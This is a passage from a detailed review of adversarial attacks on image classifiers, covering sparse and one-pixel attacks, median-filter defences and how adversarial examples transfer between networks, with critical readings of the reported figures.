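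| CIFAR-10 networks, by training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against L2 changes (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against L1 changes (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Against sparse-PGD, using the TRADES variant of adversarial training | 89.8% | 61.7% |

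Adversarial training can therefore give useful protection against pixel attacks, contrary to the 2017 result, if the training attack is strong enough. But the two networks trained against sparse-PGD also show that testing only with gradient-based attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. Neither version of sparse-PGD reduced the first network's accuracy below 75%, and nearly all of the drop to 36.2% came from Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients.

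### Combining gradients with random search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) examines why the standard test needs three attacks. It treats each attack as a search that proposes a new set of pixels and values, then decides whether to keep it. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient and keeps every proposal, even one that makes the attack worse. Sparse-RS keeps only improvements, but it makes its proposals without using the gradient.

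The paper measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of fully changing one more pixel. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, at least, the gradient was better at identifying which of the already changed pixels contributed least. Its sign was also useful for deciding whether to set a new pixel's colour values to 0 or 1.

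The resulting attack, gradient-guided random search, swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does but uses the gradient to propose better swaps. It draws new pixels at random, with a mild bias towards those that rank highly by gradient, and chooses which pixels to drop with a stronger bias towards those that seem to contribute least. It sets the new colours by the gradient's sign and keeps the swap only if the correct label's lead shrinks. It avoids proposing the same pixels again until a swap succeeds.

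The table shows robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The sparse-PGD column gives the better of its two versions.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet trained against L-infinity changes | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L2 changes | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
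| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD with TRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer trained against L-infinity changes | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

The new attack was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight of the 18 main tests, and more than one percentage point weaker in only one, the ResNet-18 in the second row. It also needs less computing. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, it takes at most the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with 70,000 for sparse-AutoAttack.

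Most of the improvement over sparse-PGD comes from rejecting bad proposals. Making the new attack accept every proposal raised robust accuracy by 9.1 to 29.2 points. The attack still needs gradients, so an attacker with only query access would need something like Sparse-RS.

Even the strongest single attack misses some images. Out of 2,000 test images, the new search fooled the TRADES network on 100 where sparse-AutoAttack had failed, but failed on 33 where sparse-AutoAttack had succeeded. Counting the successes of both attacks lowers the network's robust accuracy to 56.3%, and a better search could lower it further.

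## Changing a single pixel

Changing one pixel is the smallest possible change by the L0 measure. In the four-pixel example, changing one pixel could be enough to turn "cat" into "dog", but that pixel was a quarter of the picture. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image and a far smaller fraction of an ImageNet photograph.

### Critical pixels

Before developing their local search, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried changing single pixels at random. They call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network mislabel the image. Their test works as follows:

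1. Pick a pixel at random.
2. Replace each of its colour values with p if the value is positive, or with −p if it is negative.
3. Submit the picture, check whether the label is now wrong, and restore the pixel.
4. Repeat until the number of picks equals half the number of pixels, which is 512 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The colour values can be negative because the pictures are normalised, meaning rescaled so that zero lies between black and white. The attacker needs only the classifier's label, whereas the local search also needs a score.

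They ran the test on 1,000 random images from each dataset, counting only images that the network had labelled correctly, with p set to 1, 5, 10 or 100. Even with p = 1, changing a pixel sometimes changed the label, in one case from car to "truck" and in another from cat to "dog". Larger values of p made more pixels critical and the attack successful more often. At p = 100, an average of almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images were critical. The share was lower for MNIST, where most pixels are background, and for STL-10, where each pixel probably matters less because the photographs are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels.

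The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a value of 100 is far outside the range of real colours. Suppose that normalisation subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides by 0.25, so that black becomes −2 and white becomes +2. A value of 100 is then 50 times as far from mid-grey as white is, and no ordinary image file can store it. With values this large, even a pixel that normally has little influence can change the label. In the four-pixel example, turning the second pixel black only just brings the image to the decision boundary, but a value darker than black would take it across. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledged this problem and developed the local search because of it.

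For ImageNet photographs, they changed random sets of 50 pixels instead of single ones. They used larger values of p than before and tried up to 5,000 sets per photograph. As with single pixels, larger values of p made more of the sets critical.

### Evolving a pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) replaced the random picks with a guided search. They wanted to explore the space around ordinary pictures by moving a picture a long way in a few directions, whereas most earlier attacks could move it only a short distance in any direction.

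Their search uses differential evolution, a general-purpose method that improves a population of candidate solutions without gradients. A candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 image runs like this:

1. Create 400 candidates. Draw the coordinates evenly from 1 to 32 and the colours from a bell curve with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
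2. Apply each candidate to the original picture, submit the result and record the network's score for the target label.
3. For each candidate, create a child from three randomly chosen members of the population: child = a + 0.5 × (b − c).
4. Submit the picture with the child's change. If the target label scores higher than it did with the parent's change, the child replaces the parent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target's score passes 90%.

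Here is one update. Suppose that the three chosen candidates are

a = (12, 20, 200, 40, 90)
b = (18, 10, 250, 120, 30)
c = (10, 14, 130, 60, 110).

The difference b − c is (8, −4, 120, 60, −80), and half of it is (4, −2, 60, 30, −40). Adding this to a gives (16, 18, 260, 70, 50). The red value is above 255, so the attacker clips it to 255, and the child is an orange-red pixel at position (16, 18). The child replaces the parent only if its change gives "dog" a higher score, for example 19% compared with the parent's 12%.

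The size of each step depends on how spread out the population is. At first the candidates are scattered across the picture, so b and c differ a lot and the children land far away. As the survivors gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Each child competes only with its own parent, so one good candidate can't take over the population at once. (Earlier versions of the paper print b + c instead of b − c. This is probably a misprint, because it would put more than half of the first children's coordinates outside the picture.)

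A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ colours, so there are about 17.2 billion possible one-pixel changes. A full run of 100 generations tries 40,000 candidates, or about one in every 430,000 possible changes. For ImageNet, Su and colleagues resized the photographs to 227 by 227 pixels, which allows about 50 times as many changes, but they kept the same number of tries.

### Results and their conditions

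The first experiments used the CIFAR-10 test images distributed by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. This set has 300,000 images, many of them visibly altered by rotation, clipping, blurring or stray bad pixels. Su and colleagues used 500 of them to attack each of three networks: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network and VGG16. For each image, they ran a targeted attack for each of the nine other labels, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked.

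They then repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only images that the networks labelled correctly. For ImageNet, they ran untargeted attacks on AlexNet, keeping each child that lowered the score of the correct label.

| Network and images | Success, any wrong label | Success, one chosen label | Average confidence, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, Kaggle | 68.71% | 19.82% | 79.40% |
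| Network in Network, Kaggle | 71.66% | 23.15% | 75.02% |
| VGG16, Kaggle | 63.53% | 16.48% | 67.67% |
| AllConv, original test set | 22.60% | 3.41% | 56.57% |
| Network in Network, original test set | 35.20% | 4.78% | 60.08% |
| VGG16, original test set | 31.40% | 5.63% | 53.58% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 16.04% | – | 22.91% |

The paper's summary reports the Kaggle figures, which are two to three times as high as those for the original test set. They also include images the network had already mislabelled, because Su and colleagues treated the network's first answer as the true label. A pixel that corrected a mistake would therefore have counted as a successful attack.

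Several things changed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. The original images were cleaner, and the networks were more confident about them. Su and colleagues had also slightly modified and retrained the networks. The hardest network to fool changed from VGG16 on the Kaggle images to AllConv on the original ones. On the original set, the networks' confidence in the wrong labels was lower partly because of a new stopping rule, which ended a targeted search as soon as the target label became more probable than the original label.

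The ImageNet result comes from only 105 photographs. The winning label's average score of 22.91% is low because the search is designed to lower the correct label's score and doesn't favour any particular replacement.

Changing a few more pixels made the attack much stronger. On the Kaggle images, three pixels raised the success rate for AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53%, and five raised the rate for Network in Network from 71.66% to 86.34%. The success rates of targeted attacks rose even more, to 40.57% and 44.00% respectively.

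Which labels an attacker could reach depended on the picture. Classifiers could often be made to label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. For most pairs of labels, the attack worked about equally well in both directions, although on the original test set it turned ships into aeroplanes far more often than aeroplanes into ships. In one extreme case, an attacker could give a photograph of a dog any of the nine other labels, each with nearly 100% confidence.

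### Random guessing

Su and colleagues also tested how much the evolutionary search helped, by comparing it with random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle images.

| Network | Differential evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 71.66% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% |

They describe the random search's budget in two incompatible ways. One passage says that it made 100 tries per image, while another says that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. (The second figure also doesn't match the 40,000 children in a full run of differential evolution.)

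The meaning of the result depends on which description is correct. If an image has an even chance of changing its label within 100 random tries, then about 0.7% of all one-pixel changes to it work, or roughly 120 million changes. Evolution then had up to hundreds of times as many tries as random search, so its higher success rate is little evidence of how well it guides the search. If it takes 80,000 random tries to get the same chance, only about one change in 115,000 works. The comparison is then fairer, but vulnerable pixels are much rarer than Su and colleagues suggest when they call them "quite common".

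Differential evolution may also have little to guide it. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), which compares several search methods for one-pixel attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, points out that the scores have only a weak structure for a search to follow. The point halfway between two promising pixels isn't necessarily promising. Su and colleagues saw signs of this in their runs, where the correct label's score sometimes fell smoothly but sometimes dropped abruptly from one generation to the next.

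According to the same 2025 paper, an attacker can shrink the search by allowing only a few values per colour channel. With only 0 and 255, each pixel has eight possible colours, so a CIFAR-10 image has 8,192 possible single-pixel changes. Trying them all would take about a fifth of the queries in a full evolutionary run. This would test every pixel but miss attacks that need an intermediate colour.

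### How the headline figure changed

The best-known figures for the attack come from early versions of the paper. In October 2017, Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel could change the label of 73.8% of test images, with an average confidence of 98.7%. In another early abstract, they reported 70.97% and 97.47%. Both confidence figures are much higher than those in later versions.

| Version | CIFAR-10 images fooled | Average confidence | ImageNet photographs fooled | Average confidence |
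|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 73.8% | 98.7% | – | – |
| Another early abstract | 70.97% | 97.47% | – | – |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | 73.22% | 41.22% of 600 | 5.52% |
| May 2019 | 68.36% | 73.22% | 16.04% of 150 | 22.91% |
| Final | 67.97% | 74.03% | 16.04% of 105 | 22.91% |

In February 2018, Su and colleagues described the smaller images only as the CIFAR-10 test set. By May 2019, they had specified that the images came from Kaggle and had added the much lower results for the original set. The success rates for all three networks were the same in both versions of the paper, so the 2018 experiment almost certainly used the Kaggle images too.

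The ImageNet success rate fell by more than half between the same two versions. The new experiment used a smaller, different set of photographs and a new procedure for converting and resizing them. Su and colleagues warn that such preparation can affect the success rate. The final figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 16.04% isn't a whole number of photographs out of either 105 or 150, though it would fit 17 out of 106.

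In the 2018 version, a table listed success rates of 72.85% and 63.53% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks, and its caption concluded that one pixel was enough for most natural images. The final version has the same caption, but the rates are now 35.20% and 31.40%, which no longer support that conclusion.

### How small is a one-pixel change?

A one-pixel change is small only by the L0 measure. On average, the successful attacks changed each colour channel of the chosen pixel by 123 levels out of 255 for AllConv, 133 for Network in Network, 145 for VGG16 and 158 for AlexNet. A mid-grey value can change by at most 128 levels, so these changes are close to the largest possible.

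With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 123 levels in all three channels has an L2 size of about 0.84. That is about five times the average for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues limited the number of pixels partly because they hoped to hide the attack from people, but a bright dot on a plain background can be easy to see.

The low resolution of CIFAR-10 also helps the attacker, because one pixel covers the same share of the picture as a block of about 7 by 7 pixels in a 227-by-227 photograph. As expected, the success rate was lower on AlexNet than on any of the CIFAR-10 networks, though AlexNet is also a different network with 100 times as many labels.

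Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the result of many small changes adding up to a large effect. Su and colleagues argue that their results weaken this explanation, because if one pixel can change the label, the accumulation may not be needed. But Goodfellow and colleagues were explaining faint changes, and the one-pixel attack changes its pixel by a large amount. In a linear model with equal weights, changing one pixel's three values by 123 levels each moves the score no further than changing all 3,072 values by an eighth of a level in the right directions. A successful one-pixel attack therefore suggests that the network is unusually sensitive to that pixel or that the picture was already close to the decision boundary, as many pictures in the Kaggle set probably are. Neither possibility conflicts with Goodfellow's explanation.

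The attack also requires access to the classifier's scores and an average of 12,400 to 25,600 queries per adversarial image, depending on the network. Croce and colleagues showed with a random search that an attack allowed to change more pixels needs far fewer queries.

### Removing the pixel

A median filter replaces each value in a picture with the median of the values around it. Suppose a grey pixel has the value 103 and its eight neighbours have the values 98, 100, 101, 102, 104, 105, 107 and 110. The median of all nine is 103. If an attacker changes the middle pixel to 255, the median becomes 104, so the filter reduces a change of 152 levels to one.

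*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) tested this defence on images from several attacks. The filter restored the original prediction for 98% of the images from a pixel attack, but only 9% of those from DeepFool and 35.7% overall. Faint changes to the whole picture survive the filter better because they affect all the values from which it takes the median.

An attacker who knows about a filter can sometimes design changes that still work after filtering. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) did this by treating a median filter as part of the network under attack. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on every image with a 3-by-3 filter, and larger filters didn't force larger changes. But those attacks could change the whole image. An attacker limited to one pixel is much more constrained, because replacing one of the nine values in a 3-by-3 window can move the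 median only as far as the next value in order. That shift is small in smooth areas but could be large at a sharp edge.

Su and colleagues didn't expect their attack to resist such filters any better than other attacks on a few pixels. They objected that filtering takes time, which could matter for a self-driving car, and that its effect on ordinary accuracy was not well understood.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that more specialised defences have also worked well on small pictures. One defence, which uses a trained network to remove noise only from selected patches, stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. Another detected every attack on a set of tissue images, but also mistook ordinary flaws in the pictures for attacks. A third searched MNIST images exhaustively for altered pixels and found more than 99% of the attacks,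 but required a lot of computation.

### Later research

Morshed and colleagues searched for studies published between October 2017 and February 2026 and selected 32 for their review. Most used small images, especially from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and only four used a highly varied dataset. The studies also differed in their networks, goals and search settings, so Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the attacks by success rate.

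Much of the work made the search faster. Differential evolution remained the most common method, but an attack called RISOPA used gradient information to run up to 57 times faster with a similar success rate on CIFAR-10. OPPSLA, which searches for a short program that decides which pixels to try, needed about a third as many queries. For larger pictures, OPA4HR roughly halved the number of queries in tests on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. These improvements don't show that changing one pixel is enough to fool a classifier on most large photographs.

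In medicine, one study attacked a model that detects dividing cells in breast tissue, a sign of how fast a cancer is growing. Changing a single pixel could lower the model's confidence that such cells were present from 0.96 to 0.10, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. Making the model detect dividing cells in normal tissue was harder. The model worked on patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, so the study doesn't show what would happen with full-size medical images. Another study of medical images found that greyscale images were more resistant than colour ones, perhaps because the attacker can change only one value per pixel instead of three.

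The attack is much harder to carry out in the physical world. Camera blur, sensor noise, compression and resizing can all erase the change to a single pixel. In a physical test on traffic signs, the attack succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. Morshed and colleagues conclude that one-pixel attacks are mainly useful for finding weaknesses in a network and pose a limited threat in practice. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they write that changing one pixel can "reliably" cause high-confidence mistakes.

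None of the 32 studies measured whether vision transformers resist one-pixel attacks better than convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues suggest they might, because a transformer combines all the pixels in a patch before comparing patches, which could dilute the effect of one pixel. But a standard vision transformer combines the pixels with a weighted sum, so an extreme pixel value still has a large effect if its weight is large.

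The nearest evidence comes from attacks on more pixels. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) cites earlier work in which transformers trained on very large datasets were at least as robust as ResNets. In its own tests, the transformers were less robust than ResNets. This result may not hold for a single pixel, because the attacker could change 256 pixels, as many as a 16-by-16 patch contains.

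## How often the early attacks fooled a second model

Most of the success rates given so far are for the network the attacker used to compute the images. Some researchers also tested their images on a second network, and the share that fooled it ranged from 0% to 100%. Differences in the size of the change and in how each study counted successes explain much of that spread.

The table gives the size of the image changes in brightness levels out of 255, either as the root-mean-square change (RMS) or as the largest change to any value (max). It includes results from *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021), which later tested Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. It shows the untargeted results of Liu and colleagues as error rates rather than accuracies.

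| Attack | Source and victim | Size | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (Szegedy and colleagues) | MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data | 15 (RMS) | Victim's error rate | 5–8% |
| The same changes, enlarged | As above | 26 (RMS) | As above | 22–50% |
| One gradient-sign step (Goodfellow and colleagues) | One MNIST network; an ensemble of twelve that includes it | 64 (max) | Ensemble's error rate | 87.9% |
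| Patterned fooling images (Nguyen and colleagues) | Two ImageNet networks of the same design | No original photograph | Same top label from both | 62.8%, 65.9% |
| Patterned fooling images | AlexNet and GoogLeNet | No original photograph | Same top label from both | 17.3%, 20.7% |
| One gradient-sign step (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*) | Four Inception networks | 16 (max) | Victim's errors on images that fooled the source | 47–59% |
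| Repeated steps | As above | 16 (max) | As above | 30–46% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | As above | 16 (max) | As above | 9–15% |
| Gradient search, any wrong label (Liu and colleagues) | Five ImageNet networks | 23 (RMS) | Victim's errors on photographs that all five had labelled correctly | 61–95% |
| The same search with small changes | As above | 1.2–1.6 (RMS) | As above | 0–16% |
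| Gradient search, one chosen label | As above | 23 (RMS) | Victim gives the chosen label | 0–4% |
| Local search (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan) | Variants of one CIFAR-10 network | 3–4% of pixels | Victim's errors on images that fooled the source | 25–43% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack (Lindqvist) | Inception v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 | About 2 (max) | Victim's errors on images that fooled the source | 6–17% |

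### Transfer between digit classifiers

The first paper on adversarial examples reported that they transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained six models on MNIST: three linear classifiers with different penalties on large weights, two networks with hidden layers of 100 or 200 units, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They altered digits until one model, the source, mislabelled them all, then gave the same digits to the other models. Here are the error rates for five of the six models, with the size of the changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

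| Digits | Linear, light penalty | Linear, heavy penalty | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random noise, 0.3 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Altered for the linear model with a light penalty, 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Altered for the linear model with a heavy penalty, 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
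| Altered for the 100-unit network, 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Altered for the 200-unit network, 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Altered for the autoencoder, 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |

Attacks made for other models had almost no effect on the linear model with a heavy penalty. It mislabelled 21% to 25% of the altered digits, compared with 21.2% of the unaltered ones.

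The results for the 100-unit network are easier to interpret because it made no errors on the unaltered digits. Digits altered for the heavily penalised linear model fooled it 48.1% of the time, while random noise of twice the size fooled it only 5% of the time. However, these altered digits had the largest changes. Digits altered for the lightly penalised model, with changes less than half as large, fooled it 2% of the time.

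Transfer also depended on which network the digits were altered to fool. Digits altered for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, but digits altered for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time. Differences of one or two percentage points probably mean little, since both linear models made slightly fewer errors with weak noise than without it.

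All these models had learned from the same digits, so Szegedy and colleagues ran a second experiment. They split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had larger hidden layers. They then altered the separate test digits, and also tested the same changes after enlarging them to a size of 0.1.

| Source and victim | What differs | Victim's error, smallest change (0.06) | Victim's error, enlarged change (0.1) |
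|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Design | 26.2% | 98% |
| B to A | Design | 6.25% | 96% |
| A to C | Training digits | 5.9% | 43% |
| C to A | Training digits | 8.2% | 27% |
| B to C | Both | 5.1% | 22% |
| C to B | Both | 8.2% | 50% |

Each network mislabelled about 2% of the unaltered test digits, and random noise of either size raised this to no more than 2.8%. In five of the six pairs, the smallest adversarial changes raised the error rate only about 3 to 6 percentage points more than noise did. Enlarging these changes by about two thirds made them transfer far better, even between networks that shared no training digits.

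### One network against twelve

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether combining many networks would cancel out their weaknesses. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and used them as an ensemble. A gradient-sign step of 0.25 computed on the whole ensemble raised the ensemble's error rate to 91.1%. When they computed the step on just one member, the ensemble's error rate was still 87.9%.

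The source was only one of the victim's twelve members, so the altered digits must usually have fooled many of the others too. The step was large enough to be visible, but it seems unlikely that just any change of that size would have had the same effect. Random noise of 0.3 caused error rates of only 3% to 5% in the three nonlinear models of Szegedy and colleagues, though those were different networks.

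Adversarial training reduced transfer but did not stop it. Digits altered to fool an ordinary maxout network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and digits altered to fool the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The adversarially trained network mislabelled only 17.9% of the digits altered to fool it. An attacker with white-box access should do at least as well as one without it, so the single-step attack probably missed the adversarially trained network's worst errors.

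### Photographs and the size of the change

Liu and colleagues measured transfer between five ImageNet networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly and ran a gradient search on one network at a time, adjusting the step size to produce small or large changes. They also tested the networks with Gaussian noise. The ranges in the table cover the four possible source networks for each victim.

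| Victim | Error, small changes (RMS 1.2–1.6) | Error, noise (RMS 4.9) | Error, large changes (RMS 23) | Error, noise (RMS 23.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 6–16% | 3% | 61–81% | 17% |
| ResNet-101 | 3–14% | 1% | 62–87% | 14% |
| ResNet-50 | 2–13% | 1% | 66–83% | 22% |
| VGG-16 | 5–9% | 3% | 79–81% | 26% |
| GoogLeNet | 0–16% | 1% | 82–95% | 33% |

The small changes fooled their source network on every photograph but rarely fooled another network. The large changes usually fooled other networks too, and caused far more errors than random noise of the same size. Noise still accounts for a noticeable part of those errors, especially for GoogLeNet, which made the most errors on both the attacked and the noisy images.

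Images didn't always transfer better between models of similar design. Those computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 79% for those computed on ResNet-101 and 82% for those computed on ResNet-152.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that would fool both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. For each photograph, they computed one gradient on VGG-16 and changed the image by increasing amounts along it. To fool both networks on all the photographs, they had to allow an RMS change of about 81 levels, nearly a third of the full range from black to white. Random noise less than half that size made ResNet-152 mislabel a third of the photographs.

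A larger change wasn't always more effective on a particular photograph. In one example, ResNet-152 gave a wrong label after a small change, then switched between correct and wrong labels as the change grew. Four separate ranges of sizes fooled it.

### One step or many

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compared attacks on four Inception networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, with the examples in a different order. The third was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was Inception v4. For each test, the researchers altered 1,000 random photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

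They defined the transfer rate as the share of photographs the victim mislabelled, among those the source labelled correctly before the attack and mislabelled afterwards. They also reported the victim's error rate on all 1,000 altered photographs. The table gives both measures for an attack computed on one copy of Inception v3 and tested on the other. In the last column, a photograph counts as mislabelled only if the correct label isn't among a network's five highest-scoring labels.

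| Attack | Source's error, all images | Transfer rate | Victim's error, all images | Transfer rate, top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 65% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| Repeated steps | 78% | 46% | 51% | 15% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 100% | 13% | 32% | 8% |

The attack that fooled the source model most often transferred worst. Among images that fooled the source, 56% of those made with the single step also fooled the victim, compared with 46% of those made with repeated steps. If an attacker submits every image, these two attacks do almost equally well, because the repeated steps fool the source more often. The single step has a very large advantage if the victim's answer counts as correct whenever the right label is in its top five.

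Doubling the limit on pixel changes from 8 to 16 levels produced less than 1% more images that fooled the source model, but over 20% more that transferred.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, found the same order with very different target classifiers. They computed attacks on VGG-16 and tested them on older kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which use counts of the edge directions in each part of the picture instead of learning their own visual features. The single-step attack lowered these classifiers' accuracy more than ten-step PGD did in every test. Hsain and colleagues describe this reversal as new, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had reported the same order between neural networks in 2016.

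Across all of Hsain and colleagues' classifiers, including a small neural network, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. Some of that fall may not be due to transfer, because they trained the classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on altered copies of the same pictures. A nearest-neighbour classifier can recognise an exact copy of a training picture, and even a random change could remove that advantage.

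### Chosen labels rarely carry over

Liu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks. Each search made its source network give the chosen label for all 100 photographs, but the other networks gave it for only 0% to 4%. Increasing the RMS change from 23 to about 31 levels raised the highest rate only to 5%. At 23 levels, the other networks had the chosen label in their top five for at most 11% of the photographs. Gaussian noise never produced the chosen label.

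A targeted image that doesn't produce its chosen label can still cause a different mistake. Liu and colleagues submitted targeted images computed on VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true one for 57% of the images, but labels close to the chosen one for only 2%. The researchers judged by eye which labels were related, because Clarifai's set of labels differed from VGG-16's.

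When the attacker doesn't choose a label, networks often make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues looked at untargeted images computed on VGG-16 that two networks both misclassified. The two networks gave the same wrong label for 13% to 40% of these images, depending on the pair. If all 999 wrong labels were equally likely, they would agree on about 0.1%.

Agreement was higher on digits, where there are only nine wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a shallow softmax classifier and a radial-basis network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For the radial-basis network, the figure was 54.3%.

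These percentages leave out the digits that the second model labelled correctly. Of all the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label to 54.6% and the radial-basis network to 16.0%. The softmax classifier therefore mislabelled about 65% of them (54.6 divided by 84.6), and the radial-basis network about 29% by the same calculation.

### Fooling images

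A fooling image has no correct label, so Nguyen and colleagues counted how often two networks gave it the same label. They compared two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and two MNIST networks that differed in the same way. They made 1,000 patterned images on each ImageNet network and 300 on each MNIST network. Each row gives the results of testing each network's images on the other.

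| Measure | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Same top label from both networks | 62.8%, 65.9% | 43.3%, 48.7% |
| Same top label, with both networks at least 99% confident | 5.0%, 7.2% | 27.3%, 27.3% |

The two ImageNet networks agreed on the label more often than the MNIST networks did, although they had 1,000 labels to choose from instead of ten. But both networks were highly confident in fewer than one in ten of those agreements, compared with more than half on MNIST. The network used to make the image was the more confident of the two in at least 95% of the ImageNet agreements.

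The 5.0% and 7.2% are shares of all the images, including those on which the source was less than 99% confident. So they don't show what share of the images that scored above 99% on the source also scored above 99% on the victim.

Agreement fell much further when the second network had a different design. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of the images made on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those made on AlexNet.

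Nguyen and colleagues then evolved images against AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a close relative of AlexNet) together, aiming to raise the average of the three networks' scores. After 4,000 generations, the average had reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels, so each network gave those labels at least 70%. This shows that one image can fool several different networks, but it wasn't a test on an unseen model because the search used all three networks' scores.

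All these images were patterns. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether a second network would give their static the same labels as the first.

### Changes to a few pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan considered an attacker who can't query the victim but can query a similar network. They ran their local search on Network in Network, then tested the CIFAR-10 images that fooled it on versions of the network with different starting learning rates, filter sizes or numbers of layers. These versions mislabelled 25% to 43% of the images.

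The paper doesn't say whether the count excludes pictures that the variants would have mislabelled anyway. The original network mislabelled 12% or 17% of ordinary test pictures, depending on whether it used batch normalisation. The attack used only pictures that this network had labelled correctly, and the variants probably mislabelled a smaller share of those, so ordinary errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. Separating transfer from simple damage to the picture would also require changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

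Su and colleagues ran a separate search on each network, so the one-pixel success rates in the previous section show how often each network has a vulnerable pixel, but not whether the same pixel and colour would fool another. The local-search result is the closest available comparison, but its images had more than 30 altered pixels.

### How a transfer rate can mislead

A very high transfer rate may only mean that the attack has ruined the picture. Lindqvist ran PGD on Inception v3 with a limit of 8, a common choice for pixel values from 0 to 255. Every image that fooled Inception v3 also fooled VGG-19 and ResNet-50. But this version of Inception v3 used pixel values from −1 to 1, so a limit of 8 let the attack replace the whole photograph with noise. With the limit converted to the right scale, the transfer rates fell to 19% and 14%. An L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reached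 transfer rates of 97% to 100%, but its images were mostly blank.

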